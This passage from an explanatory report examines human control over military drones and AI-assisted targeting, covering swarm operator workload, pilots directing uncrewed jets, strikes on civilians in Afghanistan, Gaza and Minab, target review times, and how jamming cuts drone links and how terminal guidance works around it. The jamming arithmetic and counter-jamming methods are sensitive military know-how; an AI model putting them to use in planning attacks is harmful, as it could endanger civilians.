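The number of vehicles was only one cause of strain. On a day when important visitors were watching, one commander sent out 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once, and 16% of the estimates for that period showed overload. But the longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the team was restarting the system because of network failures and had few vehicles in action. Later in that shift, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles working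 at once, and the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range. In each of these two-hour shifts, the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100.

The workload figures are less reliable than their quantity suggests. Following so many vehicles is mainly a visual task, but Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They instead used a fixed value from a model they had built for a person supervising one simulated aircraft. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the two operators were not typical because they were developers with years of practice.

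The commander also relied on other people to change batteries, watch for safety hazards and run the software that passed on commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another swarm built for OFFSET, lists five human roles, including an engineer who monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. The ratio of one person to 100 robots counts only the person who gave the orders, not the staff who kept the robots working.

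The biggest difference from a real strike was how the robots identified targets. Printed tags around the town, similar to the square codes on tickets, stood for enemies, civilians and explosives. A robot's camera read the tag and software looked up its meaning, so nobody had to decide whether a man carrying a crate was a soldier or a farmer. If 100 drones in a real town each found one possible target every ten minutes, and each find took 30 seconds to check, the commander would have five minutes of checking to do every minute.

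One commander's remarks suggest that directing a swarm loses most of its advantage when a mistake could hurt someone, because the commander has to go back to choosing vehicles one by one. Adams and colleagues report that he felt "red lined" when he couldn't let the software choose the vehicles. The software had been assigning real and simulated drones alike, but launching a real one could have endangered the safety crew on the ground, so he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand.

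### Fighter pilots directing drones

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets in flight, through a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force plans to have 1,000 of these aircraft in all, with 500 ready for combat by 2032. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril. The jet's software determined how to carry them out, and the jet flew manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks. The Air Force, like Adams, compared the person in charge to a quarterback.

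The F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A drone, and directing several from one fighter is still only planned, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phi công F-22 lần đầu điều khiển UAV chiến đấu YFQ-44A Fury* (2026). Soha cites Anduril as saying this was the first time an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The drone had already fired a weapon at a simulated target in July, according to UA.News' *F-22 pilot controlled YFQ-44A drone in flight*. The Air Force has therefore tested direction from an F-22 and live firing separately.

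Earlier flights with a different drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, showed how much the controls matter. In a company-funded test in 2025, an F-22 pilot directed the drone with a tablet computer. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force Test* (2026) reports that a General Atomics executive admitted it is very hard to manage a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons. For a flight in February 2026, engineers replaced the tablet setup with software running on the F-22.

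The fan-out formula assumes that directing vehicles is the operator's only job, but a fighter pilot already has another. If flying the F-22 and watching for threats took 70% of the pilot's attention, the pilot could direct only two drones instead of the seven in the earlier example. With the 30-second target checks, the number would fall below one. Fighter pilots can direct several drones only if the drones need few instructions or someone else checks the targets.

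How much the pilot decides depends on the instruction. An order to attack one aircraft that the pilot has identified leaves the choice of target with a person, as terminal guidance does. An order to patrol an area and attack any aircraft that fits a description would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, even if a pilot gave the order from a few kilometres away. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force has not disclosed which combat tasks the YFQ-44A simulated, so the October flight could have tested either kind of order. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* reports that the pilot in a 2025 F-22 demonstration supervised the drone and could intervene, but did not approve each action.

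## How have human-machine teams and remote pilots chosen targets in war?

In the best-documented cases, remote crews watched people for hours and still mistook civilians for fighters, and a headquarters that used AI software put a school on its target list. Several people had examined the target each time, but they started from the same wrong assumption or relied on the same record. Most of the evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, which show much more about how targeting fails than about how often it fails.

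### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A Predator drone was following three vehicles about 7 miles (11 km) away, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The drone's crew sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The ground commander believed the vehicles carried insurgents trying to outflank his men, and cleared Army helicopters to attack. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

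Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay that reconstructs the attack from the Army's investigation file, describes students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and families on their way to medical appointments. Most were Hazaras, a persecuted minority, and they were travelling together for safety because the road ran through Taliban territory.

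The crew saw men moving in convoy and stopping often, and thought they saw weapons. According to the transcript of their conversations, they also took a stop for prayers as a sign that the men were Taliban. Villagers in Uruzgan pray too, so the prayers did not distinguish fighters from civilians. The convoy was just as ambiguous, since travellers who fear the Taliban have good reason to stay close together.

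Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video as the crew and reported possible children. Crew members argued among themselves about this, and the soldiers on the ground were eventually told that they were adolescents. According to Geographical Imaginations, one investigator counted 13 passages in which the crew had modified the screeners' assessments, and 19 in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm the vehicles as a good target.

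Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that a desire to use force had skewed the crew's reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the report faulted the crew because they "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The crew's squadron commander objected that the grumbling had stayed on the intercom and had not affected what the pilot told ground forces. He added that the soldier directing air support there had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the drone arrived. The essay finds merit in both accounts because others had already decided that the vehicles were a threat, and the crew reinforced the idea.

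A sharper picture might have shown the women in the vehicles, whom nobody reported before the strike. But the ground commander also did not clearly understand where the vehicles were or which way they were heading, which a map could have shown him. U.S. Forces Afghanistan blamed poorly functioning command posts for failing to give him evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The screeners might have helped more if they had spoken to him directly, because their doubts reached him through a crew that did not share them.

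### Kabul, August 2021

There was no dispute between crew and screeners to explain the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American commanders expected another attack within a day or two, and their intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

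A Reaper followed one such Corolla for about eight hours. The people watching saw it stop near a building they associated with Islamic State. They saw the driver collect a bag, which they found suspicious because the airport bomber had carried a similar one, and later saw men load heavy containers. They inferred that the car was being made into a bomb. In fact the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The bag probably held a computer, and the containers held water. The drone fired when he pulled into the courtyard of his home. The strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, and the United States called it a "tragic mistake" (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

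Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the strike to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, which led people who already believed they were following a bomber to see ordinary errands as suspicious.

Said also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though he said this was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for it. The camera had captured the fact that should have stopped the strike, and a better camera might only have made the child slightly harder to miss. Someone whose only job was to search for civilians would have had a much better chance of noticing. Said recommended measures against confirmation bias in the rooms where staff run strikes, including a person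 or team to argue against the prevailing view. An adviser with separate information would also have helped, since one call to the aid organisation could have explained the water. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, but only seconds before the missile hit.

The watchers observed for eight hours, far longer than the two minutes per object in the earlier worked example. They spent those hours adding to a theory they had formed at the start, so their watching did not produce an independent check.

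### How common is misidentification?

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses who studied civilian casualties for the American military, has argued that such errors are a leading cause of civilian deaths. He distinguishes misidentification, in which attackers hit the people they intended to hit but those people turn out to be civilians, from harm to civilians near a lawful target. He attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. If he is right, more accurate weapons would not have prevented those casualties, because the weapons hit what the crews chose.

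Using military records from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, Lewis also found that a drone strike was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. In 2013, he and Sarah Holewinski pointed to differences in training, as fighter pilots had learned more about avoiding civilian harm than drone crews had.

The underlying study is classified, so outsiders can't tell how similar the missions were, and drones may have attacked people who were harder to identify. The numbers were also small, with drones releasing only 278 of the 5,102 weapons that coalition aircraft released in Afghanistan in 2010, according to Geographical Imaginations. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that a remote crew will decide better merely because it is safe and can watch for longer.

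The same kind of mistake has happened with crewed aircraft. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz. The tankers got stuck in a river, and the fighters asked villagers to siphon off the fuel. Two American F-15 pilots proposed flying low to scatter the crowd, but the German commander on the ground overruled them and falsely declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy. Estimates of the number of civilians killed in the strike range from 60 to more than 140. The pilots had acted as a fail-safe in Scharre's sense by proposing an alternative, but people in that role must also be able to refuse a strike.

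In a 2022 report with Andrew Ilachinski, Lewis proposed using AI as a check on people, reversing the usual arrangement in which people check the machine. Software could warn a crew that a civilian had walked into view, that a vehicle was no longer the one they had been following, or that a site had changed since someone last assessed it. In Kabul, a program that only looked for children might have alerted the crew to the one in the video.

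### Kherson and the pilot's intent

Remote pilots have deliberately attacked civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, according to the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council. In May 2025 the commission published its findings on Russian drone attacks along the right bank of the Dnipro river since July 2024. It found that small drones had dropped grenades on pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars, or had flown into them. Some had hit ambulances, or struck again when neighbours came to help. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians.

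The commission drew on interviews with residents and hundreds of videos, many from Russian Telegram channels. It concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians. In October 2025 it extended its findings to parts of two neighbouring regions. Russian officials deny that their forces target civilians.

The commission based its reasoning partly on the quality of the video. A pilot who follows a cyclist down a street with a live camera can see who it is, so repeated attacks of this kind are hard to explain as mistakes. These pilots had what supporters of telepiloting hope for, including a close view and the ability to turn away until the last moment. Human control can allow a pilot to obey the law, but it does not ensure that the pilot wants to. It does at least leave an identifiable person who made the choice, and often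 a recording.

### Lavender and the Gospel

A person using a decision-support system may approve a strike without ever watching the target. The most detailed accounts concern Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. They come mainly from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, and from the Guardian.

The Gospel, a system used by the Israeli military, recommends buildings and other structures that fighters may be using as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that its intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. By early November 2023, the military said that its targeting directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets, or over 400 a day.

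Abraham reported in April 2024, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and received approval to use its lists widely. Other software signalled when a man Lavender had marked had gone home, where his family would be too. The officers said commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter.

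One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in such roles. He regarded himself as a stamp of approval. If the account is accurate, his review could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not the other errors that the officers described, such as listing a civilian who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been on the list by mistake.

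The Israeli military denied most of this. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was permitted to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met legal requirements. It also denied that its policy permitted attacks on people in their homes regardless of the harm to civilians.

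The two descriptions overlap more than they seem to, since a database that ranks people by cross-referenced evidence is a decision-support system whatever its owner calls it. They differ mainly on what analysts did next, and on that the public has only the accounts of six anonymous officers and an official statement that disputes them. The 90% figure comes only from the officers. Even if it was right for the sample, it may have become less accurate as the war scattered families and phones changed hands.

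### Maven and the school in Minab

There is a fuller account of one error from the American military's war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strikes, using Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

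On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published that investigation as of late October. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

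The error was years old. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite pictures show a wall separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating that database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

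In February, planners had to finalise more than 1,000 targets within days. The site was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. They said that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though nobody could explain why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

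Other sources say that warnings did exist. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three people said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". It isn't clear whether that platform was Maven or a system that fed data into it. If both accounts are right, staff ignored the warnings they had while trusting the software to give others.

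People then reviewed the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Suppose five reviewers each accept 10% of wrong targets. If their errors were independent, only one wrong target in 100,000 would get past all five. But when all five consult the same database, a mistake in it can get past them all, and the fifth review adds almost no protection beyond the first.

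*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at Minab. Officials were unsure whether such a check would have caught the error. It was at least the right kind of check, because it started from the civilians in the area rather than the label in the database.

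Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the analysts who had compiled and maintained the target lists. He argues that software could have prevented the strike by comparing old satellite pictures with new ones, or by searching the internet, where the school appeared in business listings. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI targeting systems amplify such failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

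On the public evidence, both are right about different steps. People mislabelled the site long before Maven processed it. The software then helped the military act on more labels in less time, and some staff treated it as a check on those labels, though nobody had designed it to be one. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, much as Lewis had suggested. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published figures.

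UN investigators blamed the United States, which they said had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Under the law discussed earlier, the failure to verify is a failure of precautions, whether a person or a program first proposed the site.

In an earlier case, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The software did not identify the vehicle, so people had to work out what it was. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The friends died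 and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the software made up for a human weakness in searching, but the team still killed the wrong people because nobody could identify what it had found.

### Do thousands of targets mean careless approval?

Critics often argue that nobody could have reviewed so many targets properly. The time available is

*minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ number of targets*

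On the first day of the war on Iran, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Over the first 38 days, the American military struck more than 13,000, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That averages about 340 a day. The table assumes that reviewers work 12-hour shifts and do nothing else.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target at 1,000 a day | Minutes per target at 340 a day |
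|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 21 |
| 50 | 36 | 106 |
| 200 | 144 | 424 |

These are minutes of one person's work. With 50 reviewers, there are 36 minutes for each target, so if five people have to approve it, each has about 7 minutes.

Only the number of targets struck is public. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, how long they worked, or how many proposed targets they rejected, all of which would change any estimate of review time per target. Basing that estimate on strikes per day is also misleading for fixed sites, because staff can review those in advance. The Minab compound had probably been on a list for years. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, so not every target had been under review for long.

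In an interview that Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) rebroadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days, each target took about five minutes. But Sankar was promoting a product, and his numbers are inconsistent. He claimed a 50-fold gain, while his figures imply a gain of at least 1,300-fold in targets per person. The figures also describe planning, which may not include the later reviews.

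Coverage of the Iran war, such as Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, includes a similar claim that some 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. The comparison comes from US Army exercises before the war, so it does not show how many people worked on the Iran war.

Enough people can therefore review a high volume of targets carefully. Having few targets doesn't guarantee care, as the Uruzgan and Kabul crews showed when they had hours for a single target. The Israeli officer, who spent 20 seconds on a target, said that he handled dozens a day, but even 60 at that speed would take only 20 minutes. He may have had other work, but on his account the short review looks more like a decision about how much checking a target deserved than the result of a lack of time.

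In Minab, even seven minutes would have been enough to search for the address online and find the school's website, or to open a recent satellite picture. Another hour studying the database entry would have revealed nothing. Haste still mattered because it gave officials a reason to skip checks that could have exposed the error. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An organisation with that aim will tend to use the time it saves to find more targets rather than to review each one for longer.

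### Why wartime records can't settle the comparison

No armed force tests people alone, software alone and the two together on similar targets during a war, so researchers have to compare periods or places that differ in many other ways.

The clearest attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilian deaths concerns Somalia. Manson reports that Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. In the two years before, the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 strikes that it attributed to the United States and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed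 civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five, though with so few strikes, chance could account for that difference.

Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let more junior commanders approve attacks. Either change could have increased civilian deaths without any software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reasonably finds no evidence that the system reduced harm, but the figures can't show that it increased harm either.

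Outsiders don't know which strikes involved AI. The American military told Airwars and the Independent that it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the military can't tell from its own records which strikes were AI-assisted, nobody can calculate separate error rates for strikes with and without AI.

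The few published accuracy figures are old and incomplete. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, which is the brittleness that Scharre described. Given the pattern in Vaccaro's meta-analyses, people might gain from using a machine that much weaker than they are. But the data include no score for analysts working with Maven and do not separate false alarms from misses. They also describe software that Palantir and others have since replaced or improved.

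Even the number of dead is in dispute. For Minab, counts range from the UN mission's 157 to at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). For the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, Airwars puts the minimum likely toll at 695, while the United States has admitted fewer than 30. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the coalition against Islamic State, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims were "often unsupported by fact", according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. With a gap this wide, the choice of count could affect a comparison between human-machine teams and machines alone more than any real difference between them.

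Inquiries also begin only after something has gone visibly wrong. When a reviewer rightly rejects a target, as the officer over Kosovo did, nobody is killed and there is rarely a public report. The rejected targets would be the best evidence of what human review contributes, but armed forces publish almost nothing about them.

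## What happens to human control when radio links are jammed?

When jamming cuts the radio link between a pilot and a weapon, people control the weapon only through decisions they made beforehand, unless another link still works. The officer over Kosovo could turn his weapon away from the church only because his radio link still worked. Pilots in Ukraine often cannot do this. Both armies there jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

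### How jamming works

A drone's receiver takes in every signal on its frequency and can't make out a weak signal underneath a much stronger one. A jammer can therefore drown out the pilot's commands, without imitating them, by transmitting enough energy on the same frequency.

The jammer usually has the advantage of distance. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so in open space a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. At the drone,

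*jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²*

A strike drone's radio link tends to fail during the final approach, just when the pilot might need to call off the strike, because the drone is flying away from its pilot and towards whatever the enemy is protecting. Suppose a jammer beside the target is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 1 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. At 250 metres from the jammer, it is 1,600 times as strong.

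Commands and video travel in opposite directions, so jamming can block one before the other. When a drone attacks an ammunition truck, a jammer beside the truck is close to the drone, which receives the commands, but far from the pilot's equipment, which receives the video. The pilot may therefore see a child come out of a nearby barn and be unable to turn the drone away.

Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jamming also frequently interferes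 with Ukrainian drones. By 2024 jammers had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, Hunder reported for Reuters in *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones*.

### Keeping the pilot connected

An army can respond to jamming by protecting the link, having the pilot choose a target before the link fails, or letting the weapon choose one itself. The last human decision comes at a very different point in each case.

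| Response | Last human decision | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| More resistant radio | Just before impact | A strong jammer close to the target can still win |
| Fibre-optic cable | Just before impact | Length and weight of the cable, which can snag or break |
| Relay drones | Just before impact | Extra drones, which the enemy can jam or shoot down |
| Terminal guidance | When the pilot marks the target, or later if the link holds | The scene can change, and the software can lose the target |
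| Autonomous weapon | Activation | Nobody checks the particular object before the strike |

Heavy jamming doesn't always end remote control. A radio that hops between frequencies is harder to jam, because the jammer has to spread its power across all of them. CSIS recounts how the American company Skydio sent Ukraine a reconnaissance drone that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its links. The V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from another American company, Shield AI, used frequency hopping and more powerful links. In a Ukrainian test in 2024, it withstood seven jammers at once. It then flew into contested territory, found an air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. Shield AI supplied much of this account, and it also credits the aircraft's onboard navigation software. Jamming is a harder problem for an exploding drone, which has to fly right up to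 the jammer, than for a reconnaissance aircraft, which can watch from a distance.

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries video and commands as light. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, which also gives off no radio signal that could reveal the pilot's position. Russia was the first to use such drones at scale, according to The Strategist, a site run by an Australian think tank. The cable's length limits the drone's range, and carrying the reel leaves less capacity for batteries or explosives. The cable can also catch on trees or lead the enemy back to the pilot.

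Relay drones shorten the last stage of the signal's journey. If a relay as powerful as the jammer flies 2 km from the strike drone, the signal from a jammer 1 km away is only four times as strong as the relay's, instead of 100 times as strong as the distant pilot's. Relays can also carry a signal over hills that would block it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russian forces use cheap Molniya fixed-wing drones as relays to reach Ukrainian supply routes 20 to 25 km behind the front.

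In a mesh network, drones pass signals to one another, so a message may still get through by another route if one relay fails. According to Hindustan Times, Russia began using these networks in 2025 and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Relays need aircraft and people to manage them, and CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable in battle.

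### Choosing the target before the link fails

Terminal guidance moves the human decision a few hundred metres farther from the target. According to the defence publisher Janes, a Ukrainian official told a forum that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, about the range at which Russian tactical jamming tends to operate.

CSIS describes a demonstration of a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot finds a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck and the software takes over. One algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps adjusting the truck's outline. The drone no longer needs commands, so a jammer beside the truck has little effect on it. As Outlook India (2026) points out, resistance to jamming doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon,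 because a person still picked the truck.

Some systems preserve a little more control. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, lets the pilot make small corrections after locking on, while the link lasts. It also has a "cruise control" mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot can then look for a target on the far side, where the link works again, but this doesn't help if the jammer is next to the target.

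A pilot who chooses the target earlier also chooses it from further away, when the truck fills less of an already grainy picture and the pilot is less likely to see what the men beside it are carrying. Once the target is chosen, the software may lose it or lock on to a different one. CSIS reports that the guidance systems have difficulty with bad weather, camouflage and fast movement. It also found that they would probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

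### How much does terminal guidance improve the hit rate?

Ukrainian officials and manufacturers report large gains, but none of their figures comes from a controlled comparison.

| Who made the claim | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, quoted by Hunder in 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Forecast |
| Soldiers and companies interviewed for CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviewees' estimates |
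| The Fourth Law, reported by Hindustan Times | Not stated | Two to five times higher | Manufacturer's claim |

Bondar is independent of the manufacturers, but her figures are ones that several military organisations and companies agreed on, not independent measurements, and all of those groups had an interest in the technology. CSIS puts the gain at three to four times, but the two ranges allow anything from 3.5 times (from 20% to 70%) to eight times (from 10% to 80%).

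The gain must also depend on the pilot. According to the same study, even highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50% of the time without help. If terminal guidance raised their rate to 80%, they would improve less than threefold. The Fourth Law's upper figure of a fivefold gain cannot apply to them, since five times 30% is more than 100%.

A much smaller gain in hit rate would still justify the cost. The Fourth Law's module starts at $150, and the company estimates that it adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone. If a drone costs 20% more but hits twice as often, each hit costs 40% less.

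Ukraine's defence ministry claims in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. The ministry gives neither the original number of strikes nor the number of attempts. The army could have achieved the same increase by flying ten times as many guided drones, with no improvement in the hit rate.

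The claim does fit other evidence that the technology has spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War was still sceptical in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A year later Axe (2026) wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone units. By his account, its large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in spring 2026 on drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front.

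In September 2026 the ministry tested systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies' systems passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts, and the ministry's testers recommended buying them. That standard is fairly lenient. A system that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing, and if all seven hit 70% of the time, five or six would pass on average. The ministry's account also mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. The test therefore showed that the drones could follow a vehicle, but provided little evidence of how often they would follow the wrong one.

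A higher hit rate also doesn't improve the pilot's choice of target. Suppose pilots launch 1,000 drones and mistakenly aim 50 of them at civilian vehicles. Seven or eight of those 50 hit at a 15% hit rate, and 37 or 38 hit at 75%. Mistakes remain 5% of all hits, and an army that needed a fixed number of hits could launch fewer drones. But a pilot who marks the wrong truck is much more likely to destroy it and has less time to notice the mistake.

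### How long does a human choice stay valid?

A pilot who marks the truck has judged both what it is and who is near it. The truck will probably still contain shells a minute later, but a child could reach it much sooner. At 90 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds and 1,000 metres in 40. A child walking at an ordinary pace covers about 24 metres in 20 seconds, which could be enough to get from the farmhouse to the truck.

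Suppose that people come into the yard at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that someone has come in since a person last looked is

*1 − e^(−t ÷ T)*

where *t* is the time since that last look and *T* is the average time between arrivals.

| Time since a person last looked | Chance that someone has entered the yard |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.5% |
| 20 seconds | 3% |
| 40 seconds | 6% |
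| 30 minutes | 95% |

The numbers are invented, and the risk would be far higher in a market street than in a farmyard. But the example shows why terminal guidance and a long autonomous search pose different problems, even though both continue without a link. In this yard, a pilot using terminal guidance accepts a small risk that the scene will change, and can weigh it against the value of destroying the shells. If a drone searches alone for half an hour, earlier observations reveal almost nothing about who will be there when it strikes. The target's status can also change if a soldier puts down his rifle and raises his hands in the last 20 seconds, when nobody can accept his surrender.

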